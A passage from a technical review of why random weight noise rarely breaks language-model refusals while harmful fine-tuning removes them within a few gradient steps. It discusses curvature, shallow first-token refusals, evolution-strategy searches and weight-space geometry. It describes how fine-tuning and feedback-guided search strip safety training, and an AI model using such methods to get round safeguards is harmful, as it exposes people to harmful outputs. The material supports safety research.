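If the noise has length σ√d, the average damage is ½σ²Tr(F), and the number of dimensions cancels again. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) proves that, with noise scaled to the size of each weight, the average rise in loss divided by σ² approaches half the trace of the loss's curvature matrix as the noise shrinks. A random-noise test therefore approximately measures total curvature. It doesn't measure how much of that total belongs to the sharpest direction, and two models with the same trace could have very different worst cases.

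The Sudoku experiment shows both slope and curvature. Dailey and colleagues made 300 noisy copies of the model at each of several noise levels and scored them on 800 puzzles. Before training, more noise made the scores vary more but hardly changed their average, as expected on a slope. After 100 updates, more noise clearly lowered the average. By the 500th update, copies with σ = 0.001 scored several standard deviations below the original, as expected near a peak. So as a model gets better at a task, noise that once hardly changed the average score can start to lower scores consistently. Which case applies to refusals depends on how close safety training has brought the model to an optimum.

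### Is the noise small enough?

The figures for Qwen2.5-7B allow a rough test. The results below are arithmetic on published distances and not measurements of sensitive directions.

If harm lies along a single direction, random noise will almost never move the model as far along it as harmful fine-tuning does. Noise with σ = 0.003 typically moves the model 0.003 units along that direction, while harmful fine-tuning moved it 0.071. That is about 24 standard deviations, and the probability of noise moving the model that far is below one in 10¹²³. The 100,000 random perturbations that Chen and colleagues drew would have no realistic chance of including one that did.

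But researchers often describe safety as depending on a subspace with many dimensions. Within a subspace of k dimensions, the typical length of the noise is

σ√k

This reaches 0.071 when k is about 560. So in a subspace of 560 dimensions out of 7 billion, the noise moves the model as far as the whole harmful fine-tuning run did. If every movement of that size within the subspace removed refusals, the noise would have removed them too.

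Many proposed safety subspaces are much larger than this. Springer and colleagues cite a study in which pruning a particular 3% of the weights made safety collapse, while pruning a random 3% had negligible effects. In a model with 7 billion weights, 3% is 210 million. Noise with σ = 0.003 moves those weights alone by about 43 units, roughly 600 times the fine-tuning distance. The model stays safe under this noise, so the 3% can't be a region in which every small movement is dangerous. This is consistent with the pruning result, because pruning sets weights to zero, which is a much larger change than slightly disturbing them.

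The test also depends on which fine-tuning distance is right. If it is 26.91, as in the first version of the paper by Chen and colleagues, k would be about 80 million instead of 560. A subspace could then explain the contrast much more easily, but the 3% of weights would still be too many.

If 0.071 is right, a small "safety subspace" doesn't explain enough by itself. There are three ways to complete the explanation, and they can be combined.

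One way is for the subspace to be very small, with far fewer than 560 dimensions. The existing theory doesn't require this. Springer and colleagues prove that if safety depends on q dimensions of the model's internal representations, the Fisher matrix for a square weight matrix of width w has rank at most qw. For a width of 4,096 and a single sensitive dimension, the bound allows up to 4,096 sensitive directions in one weight matrix. The true number may be much smaller.

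The subspace could also be larger but very uneven, with most of its curvature in a few directions. In the quadratic model, noise does ½σ²Tr(F) of damage on average, while a step of 0.071 along the sharpest direction does ½(0.071)²λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of F. The step does more damage than the noise only if the trace is less than 560 times λ₁, and more than ten times as much only if the trace is less than 56 times λ₁. That is hard to satisfy when the trace is a sum of 7 billion terms.

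Chen and colleagues found nearly identical curves along different random directions, which suggests that many directions contribute to the model's eventual collapse under noise. If all the damage came from one direction, it would vary widely between random draws, because some draws would move far along that direction and others hardly at all. The standard deviation of the damage would be 141% of the average, compared with 45% for ten equally curved directions and 6% for 560. This is only indirect evidence about harmful fine-tuning, because the collapse also destroys the model's general abilities and may have little to do with the direction in which harmful fine-tuning moves.

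The remaining possibility is that the signs of the movements and how they combine matter. Suppose that compliance depends on the sum of 1,000 coordinates. A directed step with a total length of 0.071 can raise each coordinate by about 0.0022, which raises the sum by 2.2. Noise moves each coordinate further, by about 0.003, but roughly half go up and half go down. The sum therefore changes by only about 0.09, which is 24 times less than with the directed step.

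This would hold however many coordinates were involved, so the limit of 560 doesn't apply. The quadratic model leaves it out because, in that model, moving forwards or backwards along an eigenvector does the same damage. Real models aren't always so symmetric. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-chat complied with the virus request on one side of the random line but not on the other, and some noisy copies of Vicuna became safer. These are only a few examples, at much larger distances for Llama, but they suggest that safety training doesn't leave refusal at an exact maximum.

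If sign matters, about half of all random directions point slightly towards harm, but their component in that direction is too small to have much effect.

Such slight tendencies can be useful on ordinary tasks. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) tested 1,000 random perturbations with σ = 0.001 on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. In the larger models, many perturbations improved scores on reasoning tasks, and the share that helped grew with model size. Perturbations that helped most with one task tended to hurt others. Gan and Isola then generated thousands of perturbed models, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by voting. This was often as good as standard training methods, although some of the gains came from better formatting.

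Although a random direction usually misses everything important, a search through 5,000 draws can select one that moves nearly four standard deviations in a useful direction. With σ = 0.001, that is about 0.004 units, which may be enough to improve a maths score. A similar search may well find copies that refuse slightly less often, though none of the seven tasks used to compare perturbations measured refusals. Matching a directed movement of 0.071 along a single direction by luck would take an impossibly large number of draws.

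### How concentrated curvature is in language models

The most direct evidence on whether uneven curvature can explain the contrast comes from Springer and colleagues, who measured Fisher eigenvalues on safe responses. They calculated gradients for 100 responses from the BeaverTails safety dataset, handled each weight matrix separately and compressed its gradients to 4,096 numbers with a random projection. In every type of matrix, a few eigenvalues were large and the rest dropped off sharply.

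Part of this pattern would appear in any model. A Fisher matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so if each response contributed one gradient, nearly all of the 4,096 eigenvalues had to be zero. The steep fall among the first 100 is more informative, but the data can't show whether many small curvatures follow them.

Small samples can also exaggerate the largest eigenvalue. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) includes a test of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, on Pythia-70M, a small research model. When the sample shrank from 1% of the training data to 0.01%, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue grew. Its negative eigenvalues, which the Fisher matrix cannot have, also became more prominent.

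*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) found little change in the larger Pythia-160M when the sample grew thirtyfold from about 1,000 examples. Perhaps 100 examples are too few but 1,000 are enough, though the two studies differ in other ways.

Granziol and Juarev also give a reason to be careful about examining each weight matrix separately. They compared the full Hessian of two language models with an approximation that ignores interactions between layers. For a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, the average error was 94% of the size of the quantity they were estimating. For a DeepSeek coding model with 1.3 billion weights, it was 121%, and the approximate result pointed in an almost unrelated direction. If refusals depend on coordinated changes across layers, examining each matrix's spectrum separately could miss the sharpest direction.

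Their full spectra do show some concentration. In Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights, a few eigenvalues stand well apart from the rest. They also estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights and found very large negative eigenvalues, so the loss curves steeply downwards in some directions. They used only ten iterations of their algorithm and text sequences of 64 tokens, and they call that plot merely indicative. Negative curvature can cancel positive curvature in the trace, so noise could leave the average loss unchanged even though the loss curves steeply upwards in some directions and downwards in others.

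*Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the Hessian spectrum of a version of Llama 2-7B fine-tuned for maths, a model closer to the ones in the safety experiments. The calculation describes each weight matrix by its singular values, which are far fewer than its weights, and ignores interactions between blocks. The eigenvalues fall off roughly as a power law, except for a sharper drop at the end.

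A power law can look highly concentrated and still have a heavy tail. Suppose that the i-th eigenvalue of a model with 7 billion weights is λ₁/iˢ. The exponent s then determines whether noise of 0.003 per weight does more damage than a step of 0.071 in the sharpest direction:

| Exponent s | Trace divided by largest eigenvalue | Noise damage divided by directed damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 167,000 | 300 |
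| 0.8 | 460 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 23 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 2.6 | 0.005 |

These calculations assume idealised spectra. With an exponent of 1 or more, curvature alone could explain why the noise is harmless and the directed step isn't. With an exponent of 0.5, the tail would make the noise far more damaging, even though the spectrum might look concentrated on a plot because the thousandth eigenvalue would be only 3% of the first.

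Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) showed in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that training a small number of variables, which together control all the weights, can work as well as training every weight freely. A few well-chosen combinations of weights are therefore enough for fine-tuning, which makes it less surprising that a compact change can alter a model's behaviour. The finding is sometimes taken as evidence that only a few directions matter, but it does not show that the model is insensitive to all the others.

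Apart from the safety measurements by Springer and colleagues, these spectra are for ordinary text or maths, and the spectrum for refusals may differ. It would be useful to compare the trace for a refusal loss with the curvature along an actual harmful fine-tuning direction in the same model. Researchers could estimate the trace by adding very small noise to the weights and averaging the rise in loss. Granziol and Juarev's method finds the curvature along a known direction with only two gradient calculations over the dataset. If the trace were thousands of times larger than that curvature, uneven curvature couldn't explain a harmful step of 0.071, and the slope would have to explain it instead.

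## How harmful fine-tuning finds the way out in a few steps

A random direction contains no information about what a model does. Harmful fine-tuning uses a gradient to choose every step. One gradient calculation on a few examples gives the slope of the loss for each of the model's 7 billion weights.

### What the gradient measures

Suppose a training example consists of a request x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, write the standard fine-tuning loss as

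L(θ) = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

averaged over the examples. Here p is the probability that the model gives to each token, given the request and the answer so far. In harmful fine-tuning, a lower loss means that compliance has become more likely.

A short step of length r in direction u changes the loss by about r(∇L·u). The loss falls fastest in the direction opposite the gradient, because the dot product is most negative when the two vectors point opposite ways. Backpropagation, the standard method of calculating gradients, finds this direction without a search. It works backwards through the network to calculate the loss's slope with respect to every weight at once, which takes roughly as much computation as running the model twice more.

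Within the safety basin, the attack success rate that researchers plot is flat. Harmful fine-tuning can still find a way out because it follows the log-probability of compliant answers, which keeps changing while the model continues to refuse. If the probability of a refusal falls from 99.9% to 95%, the model still refuses nearly every time, but compliance has become 50 times as likely.

The test requests differ from the training examples, so the gradient must also capture something general. Because the gradient is an average over the examples, slopes they share add up, while slopes specific to one request partly cancel. The most obvious thing compliant answers on different subjects share is that they comply, which is probably why training on a few of them can change a model's replies to hundreds of other requests.

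### How the steps add up

For each weight, Adam and its close relative AdamW keep a running average of recent slopes, m, and another of their squares, v. They then move the weight by about

η m / √v

If the slope is similar at every step, m/√v is close to 1 or −1, and the weight moves by about η however small the slope is. If the slope keeps changing sign, m stays close to zero and the weight barely moves. A step in which all d weights move by η has a length of

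√(dη²) = η√d

With η = 0.00001, that is 0.84 units for a model with 7 billion weights.

Adam's first step uses only the sign of each slope. If the slopes follow a bell curve, the cosine between this step and the downhill direction is still about 0.80, compared with a typical 0.000012 for a random direction.

If T steps of length s all point the same way, they take the model sT units from its starting point. Random steps partly cancel out and take it only about s√T units away. A hundred steps of length 0.84 would take the model 84 units away in a straight line but about 8.4 in a random walk.

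Harmful fine-tuning can remove the refusals within six steps. Over so few steps, moving in a consistent direction instead of wandering gives an advantage of only a factor of 2.4, while pointing in the right direction from the start gives a factor of up to √d, or about 84,000.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, measured both kinds of movement on harmless tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. A run using gradient-based reinforcement learning reached 74.5% accuracy and ended 1.00 unit from the starting point. A run using an evolution strategy, the same method of averaging scored noise used in the Sudoku experiment, reached 75.1% but ended 87 units away.

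The larger distance is almost exactly that of a random walk. The square of a random walk's distance is α²Td/N, where α is the step size, T the number of updates, d the number of weights and N the number of noisy copies per update. With α = 0.00075, 100 updates, 4 billion weights and 30 copies, the formula gives a distance of 86.6. After training on three more tasks, the formula gives 173.2, and the measured distance was 173.0.

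The gradient-based run also moved the model less far than it could have. Its learning rate started at 0.00001, so a full-size AdamW step would have covered 0.63 units. Even with the rate falling steadily towards zero, 20 passes through the data could have moved the model more than 6 units. Yet about 88% of the weights ended within 0.00001 of where they began. The slopes of most weights may have kept changing sign, so that their updates partly cancelled. Rounding may also have contributed. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.00001 can be lost.

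So η√d is an upper limit on the length of a step rather than a typical length. Ten full-size steps with η = 0.00001 would cover 8.4 units, over a hundred times the 0.071 that Chen and colleagues list for their harmful run. A much smaller learning rate, rounding, or training only some of the weights could explain the gap, but the gap adds to the doubts about the 0.071 figure.

### Why so little has to change

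A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

p(answer) = p(first token) × p(the rest, given the first token)

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by shrinking only the first factor. Qi and colleagues found that it does roughly this when they compared Llama-2-7B-chat with its base model, the version from before safety training. The two models' probabilities on harmful answers differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, the chat model began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

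Those opening words strongly affect what follows. The Llama-2-7B base model, which had no safety training, answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully. When Qi and colleagues started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. When the aligned model was given the opening of a harmful answer, it continued that answer about half the time.

The same pattern determines where the gradient is large. A model gives each possible token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the training token has probability p, the slope of −log p with respect to that token's score is −(1 − p). When the aligned model gives a compliant opening token a probability of 0.1%, the slope is close to its maximum size of 1. Once the answer is under way, the model may give the next token a probability of 90%, which makes the slope only 0.1 in size.

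Qi and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples. The loss and its gradient were much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones, and the probabilities of those tokens changed the most. The attack success rate rose very quickly:

| Gradient steps | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

A steady increase in log-odds can produce a jump in probability like this. Suppose a compliant opening starts with a probability p of 0.1%, and each step adds 2 to its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The probability is then 5% after two steps, 75% after four and 99% after six. The measured rates start to rise sooner and level off lower, as expected for an average over requests that the model refuses with varying firmness.

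To test whether the opening tokens matter, Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning loss that protects them. It multiplies each token's usual gradient by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was in the aligned model. The weight shrinks quickly for the first five tokens and slowly for the rest. A tenfold rise in probability cuts it to about 0.02 for the second to fifth tokens, but only to 0.89 for later ones. After training on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-chat had an attack success rate of 4.6% with this loss and 88.9% with the ordinary one. For Google's Gemma-1.1-7B, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%.

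This is good evidence that harmful fine-tuning works largely by changing the opening tokens of the model's responses. The protective loss helps as a defence only if whoever runs the training chooses to use it. A company offering fine-tuning as a service might do so, but an attacker with a copy of the weights would not.

Extending refusals deeper into the answer didn't solve the problem either. Qi and colleagues trained another version of Llama-2-7B-chat to refuse even after a harmful answer had begun. When its answer was started with five harmful tokens, it gave a harmful answer 2.8% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the original model. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still break its safety, although the attacks succeeded less often in several cases. Shallow refusals help explain why safety collapses so quickly, but gradient updates can also change the model's behavior on later tokens.

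*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) still finds the shallow pattern in ordinary safety training. It compares standard preference training with a version that introduces the training material in stages. Deep in the response, between positions 20 and 100, average suppression of unsafe tokens across three models was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the staged version.

Harmful fine-tuning also seems to leave much of the model's knowledge about harm intact. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using an aligned model's internal activations, then applied it unchanged to the same model after harmful fine-tuning. Across six models, it still ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one between 75% and 99.5% of the time.

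Safety training explains little of this separation, because base models without it separated the prompts almost as well. Vocabulary explains some of it, since a classifier that only counted words scored about 84%. But when Lee and colleagues copied the aligned model's activations at a suitable layer into the damaged model, the damaged model refused again, even though its later layers still had the updates from harmful fine-tuning. The fine-tuning seems to have broken the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, which should require a much smaller change than erasing the model's representation of harm.

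### How few examples are enough

The best-known results are for old models. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples and raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%, according to the summary by Chen and colleagues. Peng and colleagues describe another early experiment, in which Zhan and colleagues used 340 examples to remove GPT-4's protections with 95% success.

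Peng and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples. For Llama-2-7B-chat, the attack success rate was 85.2% after ten examples, 90.2% after 50 and 95.4% after 100. For Vicuna-7B-v1.5, it rose from 2.5% before fine-tuning to 89.2%, 94.0% and 96.7% with the same numbers of examples. The first ten examples accounted for most of the increase in both models, as one would expect if the examples share a direction.

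Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Yi-1.5 generations, most with 8 to 14 billion weights. These models date from 2024, so they are newer than Llama 2 but no longer the latest. Before the attack, they refused 91% to 100% of AdvBench requests in fluent text. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, they refused 0% to 6%, and Llama Guard 3 rated 84% to 98% of the replies unsafe. The number of examples needed to break refusals varied by model.

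Lee and colleagues also tested whether freezing part of the model would preserve refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, they froze the first 18 of 32 layers, including the layer at which copying the aligned model's activations had restored refusals. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the model refused at most 1% of requests. Freezing layers also failed to preserve refusals in the other five models, although in all six, Llama Guard 3 rated fewer replies unsafe than after fine-tuning with no layers frozen.

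This result suggests that many directions lead out of the safe region, so the single harmful direction v in the earlier calculations is a simplification, though a useful one. If training cannot change some of the weights, the gradient gives the steepest direction available in the remaining weights. Random noise can still fail to leave the safe region, because its movements along these directions are short and uncoordinated.

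### Random noise with a score

In the random-noise tests, nobody used the result of one perturbation to choose the next. Evolution strategies add exactly this. Suppose R is a score, g is its gradient and ε is a vector of standard Gaussian noise. For small σ, a noisy copy of the model scores about

R(θ + σε) ≈ R(θ) + σ(g·ε)

If we multiply each noise vector by its copy's score and average over many copies, the R(θ) term vanishes because the noise averages to zero. The average of (g·ε)ε is g, so σg remains. Random noise and a score are therefore enough to estimate the gradient without backpropagation.

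The estimate also contains a lot of leftover noise. Dailey and colleagues trace attempts to deal with it back to Rechenberg's original 1965 method, which compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better. Later versions averaged over the whole population, and a 2017 analysis found that the average followed the gradient when the population contained thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies.

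Evolution strategies seemed impractical for models with billions of weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier implementations used populations of 10,000 or more copies for networks with at most a few million weights. Its own method needed only 30 copies to train models with up to 8 billion. On the Countdown task, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 55.1%. It raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 8.1% to 61.2%, compared with 51.3% for the best reinforcement learning run.

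This can work even if none of the 30 copies is better than the original. In experiments by Dailey and colleagues, training often reached a stage where every noisy copy scored worse than the original, yet adding the weighted average of the noise vectors kept improving the original.

This is possible because all the noise vectors have almost the same length. If the score curves downwards in many directions, every copy loses about the same amount, and subtracting the average score removes this shared loss. The remaining differences come partly from the slope. Supporting this, Dailey and colleagues found that copies that did relatively well under strong noise also tended to do so when the same noise was weaker. They also tried moving only in the direction of the best copy at each update, which improved the model less than using the weighted average did.

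A search can learn which direction leads to unsafe behavior by comparing noisy copies that are all still safe, so it doesn't need to hit an unsafe one by chance. A test that only counts the unsafe copies ignores the differences among the safe ones, so we can infer little from its result about how hard it is to find an unsafe direction with feedback.

The number of perturbed copies a search needs depends on how it scores them. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) contrasts earlier work that used a smooth loss and needed only one pair of opposite perturbations with work that used a pass-or-fail score and a population of about 30. With a coarse score and too few copies, almost no pair gives a usable signal, and training stalls. The floor of the safety basin is an extreme case: if every copy refuses every request, they all get the same pass-or-fail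 score, and the search has no direction to follow.

In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), larger models did not need more copies per update, even though they had more directions to search. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights got worse late in training with 8 or 16 copies but kept improving with 32 or 64. For the versions with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, 16 copies did nearly as well as 64. Pretraining seems to matter here, since *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that training a language model from scratch with evolution strategies does require many copies per update.

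When direct evolution strategies are used on large language models, only a tiny part of each update lies along the useful direction. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that this makes them ineffective and unstable, but the results on Countdown show that a tiny part can be enough if the rest of the update does little harm to the model.

The irrelevant movement can still do harm. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in turn, its score on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy but rose to 78.3% with the gradient-based method.

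As in the Sudoku experiment, the useful movement on Countdown was tiny. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to 75.1% over the 100 updates, although the expected movement in any consistent direction adds up to at most 0.075 units. A directed change of 0.071 could therefore plausibly remove a model's refusals, even if ten AdamW steps would normally cover a greater distance.

### Whether useful models are rare

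Evolution strategies show that feedback can make up for the rarity of useful directions. Gan and Isola make a stronger claim, that useful models are not rare in the first place. They define the density of solutions around a model as

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

where s is the score on a task, ε is Gaussian noise and m is the required improvement. Because this density rises with model size, they describe small models as searching for a needle in a haystack and large ones as living in a thicket of specialists.

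If this were true of every behaviour, adding random noise should easily produce harmful models too. But the density depends heavily on the required improvement, m. When m is close to zero, a high density is expected, because about half of all random directions improve performance at least slightly.

For some tasks, Gan and Isola found that most perturbations raised accuracy. A slope alone can't explain this, because every direction that raises accuracy has an opposite direction that lowers it. Accuracy must also curve upwards on average around the original model. Random noise therefore does affect some things that matter.

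Many of the improvements are shallow. One GSM8K test combined the best 50 of 3,000 perturbed copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. On 19.0% of the problems, the original model's answer was already correct, and the combined system only put it into the format that the marking program expected. On another 12.3%, the combined system solved a problem that the original had got wrong. A single selected copy did substantially worse than the group of 50.

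The shallow gains pose a problem for the rarity argument. If random noise can easily change how a model formats its answers, perhaps it can also change whether they begin with "I cannot". Gan and Isola also suggest there may be thickets of personalities.

The difference may depend on how many of the model's answers are close to changing. A model that gets 80% of maths problems right probably has many others almost right, and a small weight change can be enough to correct them. A model that refuses 99.8% of AdvBench requests has few borderline cases. There are probably more on HarmBench, where noise did raise Llama-3-8B's attack success rate. The density of less safe models therefore probably depends on the test set as well as on the model.

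Random noise seems to produce few models as unsafe as a harmfully fine-tuned one. Gan and Isola measured density with noise of σ = 0.001. At three times that noise, Qwen2.5-7B still has an average safety score of 0.9, so at most one noisy copy in eight could answer at least 80% of AdvBench requests. The safety curves are similar along different random directions, which suggests that far fewer do.

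## Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions compared at equal length

Harmful fine-tuning differs from random noise in both the length and the direction of the weight change. To isolate the effect of direction, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) change an aligned model's weights by equal lengths along random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions, and compare how quickly its abilities and refusals disappear.

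### One scale for every direction

For a fine-tuned model, Chen and colleagues take the arrow from the aligned checkpoint to the fine-tuned one, Δθ, and rescale it to √d, the length of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1:

δ = √d · Δθ / ‖Δθ‖

The model is tested at θ₀ + αδ, as it is with noise. Two models with the same α are then equally far from θ₀, whatever the direction of the change. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, α = 0.003 is a distance of 251 units.

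The worst-case direction is the solution to an optimisation problem. Among all arrows of length √d, it is the one that raises a chosen loss the most:

maximise L(θ₀ + αδ) subject to ‖δ‖ = √d

A gradient-based search for the worst-case direction needs a loss that changes smoothly. It can't check every direction in a space of 7 billion dimensions, so it may find a bad direction that isn't the worst. The shortest way out of the safe region could therefore be shorter than the one the search finds.

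As the weight change grows, performance stays flat and then collapses along random directions, but falls steeply along the worst-case direction. The direction of harmful fine-tuning is nearly as bad as the worst case, as Chen and colleagues also conclude in the ICLR version. Directions from benign fine-tuning, including on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, fall between the random and worst-case directions.

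It makes sense that harmful fine-tuning comes close to the worst case for safety, because it follows a gradient similar to the one used to search for the worst direction. That search makes refusals less likely, while harmful fine-tuning makes compliance more likely. At the first token of a reply, these are almost the same, since the probabilities of all possible tokens must add up to 1.

The weight change that most damages safety isn't necessarily the worst one for anything else. Chen and colleagues show this with models fine-tuned on two datasets, one of secure code and one of insecure code, which contains security holes. Models that learn to write insecure code can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

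Along these code directions, the distance over which the model stays safe shrinks, but the distance over which it keeps its general knowledge does not. Random noise doesn't separate the two distances this way for Qwen2.5-7B. The secure code is a control. If training on it also shortens the safe distance, the security holes can't be the cause. One possible cause is that the assistant never refuses in the training examples.

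### How far the fine-tuned models actually are

The rescaled curves compare directions, but most fine-tuned models are nowhere near 251 units from where they started. Chen and colleagues list the actual distances, which we can convert to the α scale by dividing by √d:

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Distance | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench | 0.071 | 0.00000085 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, shorter distance | 0.25 | 0.000003 |
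| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, longer distance | 3.14 | 0.000038 |
| Official long-context version | 152 | 0.0018 |
| Random noise | 251 | 0.003 |

Distance from the aligned checkpoint predicts harm poorly. The harmful run is the closest in the table, while the official version for long documents is over 2,000 times as far away. All four fine-tuned models are closer to the checkpoint than the noisy copies are. Harmful fine-tuning can therefore leave the safe region well inside the radius at which random noise breaks the model, by moving in a direction in which the region is thin.

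This conclusion also holds for the 26.91 units listed in the paper's first version. But it needs evidence that the model is unsafe at such a short distance, and Chen and colleagues give no safety score for the checkpoint at 0.071. They rescale the change that led to that checkpoint and show that safety collapses much further out in the same direction.

The curve can't fill this gap, because even with a point at every 0.0001 on the α scale, the first one after the origin would be 8.4 units from θ₀, more than 100 times as far as the checkpoint. So we can't treat 0.071 as a measured upper limit on the exit distance. The run plausibly removed the model's refusals, since other harmful runs have done so within six steps, but those runs used different models and training settings.

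Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples and reported both a safety result and the average length of the change to each weight matrix. The average was 0.202 after one pass through the examples, or 25 steps. They trained all seven of the main weight matrices in each of 32 layers, 224 in total. The whole update was therefore about 0.202 × √224, or 3 units long, if the changes were similar in size, and somewhat longer if they were uneven.

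By then, the model refused at most 20% of AdvBench requests, compared with 92% to 96% before. After five passes, the update was about 9 units long and the model refused none.

Liu and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B, a closely related model. Their strongest noise was probably about 180 units long, or about 60 times as long as the harmful update, yet it did far less damage, leaving attack success at no more than 28%. This ratio of lengths is much smaller than the 3,500 suggested by Qwen's figures, but it doesn't depend on an untested checkpoint.

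A distance of 3 units also allows for a larger safety subspace. Noise of 0.002 per weight would move a model 3 units within a subspace only if the subspace had about 2 million dimensions. With the 0.071 figure and slightly stronger noise, 560 dimensions were enough. A subspace with thousands of sensitive directions is therefore more compatible with random noise being harmless than Qwen's figures suggested.

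The rescaled curves are also a poor guide to benign checkpoints. To place the Alpaca models 251 units from θ₀, we have to multiply their updates by 80 or 1,000. If damage grows with the square of the distance, multiplying an update by 1,000 multiplies the damage by a million. A steep curve would show that the direction is sensitive, but not that the original Alpaca model was damaged.

### The direction of safety training

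So far, the dangerous directions have come from gradients. Yang and colleagues try to identify them from the geometry of safety training. They subtract the weights of the base model from those of the aligned model:

d_aligned = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned

To compare this alignment direction with harmful fine-tuning, they sampled 20 directions for each model and recorded the largest change that still met a safety threshold:

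| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues describe these values as relative, so the ratios are more informative than the lengths. The ratios confirm in three models that harmful directions leave the safe region after a short distance. They don't show that the alignment direction is unusually safe, because the table has no figure for random directions.

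Moving along the alignment direction may even be less safe than moving along a random one. If the values are on the same scale as the layer-by-layer plots by Peng and colleagues, Llama-2 keeps refusing up to about 0.13 along the alignment direction. On one random line, the same model still refused a request about computer viruses at 0.25, though it complied at −0.25. One line and one request are weak evidence, but they show why a random baseline is needed.

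The measure also ignores the sign of α, which separates forward moves from backward ones. It records only the largest safe size of α, so a direction can score high even if only one side is safe. Moving far enough backwards along the alignment direction leads to the base model, which answered most harmful instructions in the tests by Qi and colleagues. This supposedly safe direction is therefore unsafe on at least one side.

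### Does a right angle mean danger?

Yang and colleagues make the broader claim that movement at right angles to the alignment direction is what destroys safety. As evidence, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10 to 500 examples from each of four harmful datasets and compared the resulting directions with the alignment direction. The average cosine was 0.00063, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. They take this as a sign that harmful updates are especially close to a right angle.

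In degrees, the angles are 89.96 and 89.51, so harmless random noise is almost perfectly perpendicular to safety training too.

Whether the harmful cosine is unusually small depends on how much of the model goes into each comparison, because chance cosines shrink as the number of weights grows:

| Weights in each comparison | Typical chance cosine | Harmful cosine of 0.00063 |
|---|---|---|
| All of Llama-2-7B (6.7 billion) | 0.000012 | 52 times chance |
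| One 4,096 × 4,096 matrix (17 million) | 0.00024 | 2.6 times chance |
| About 14,000 weights | 0.0085 | 13 times below chance |

If each comparison used the whole model or one large matrix, the harmful directions are further from perpendicular to the alignment direction than expected by chance. But the figure for random directions matches chance only if each comparison used a much smaller piece of the model, of roughly 14,000 weights.

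In that case, the harmful figure is surprisingly low. A single pair of random vectors would give a cosine that close to zero about 6% of the time, but an average over many pieces of the model would not. Harmful updates may avoid the alignment direction, or the two averages may treat positive and negative cosines differently. If the harmful cosines kept their signs, they could partly cancel out. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

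The random averages for the six sample sizes range only from 0.008481 to 0.008491. Single cosines between random vectors would vary far more, so each figure is probably an average over a very large number of small comparisons.

Yang and colleagues also report that the harmful updates have a low effective rank, averaging 179, compared with about 700 for the alignment difference and about 4,000 for the full weight matrices. Effective rank roughly counts the independent directions that carry most of a matrix's change. These figures fit the idea that harmful fine-tuning is compact, but a low rank alone doesn't show that an update is harmful, since the alignment difference also has one.

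### Direction or just distance?

The strongest practical evidence for the claim is a training method based on it. AsFT adds a penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

L = L_task + λ‖C⊥ΔW‖²

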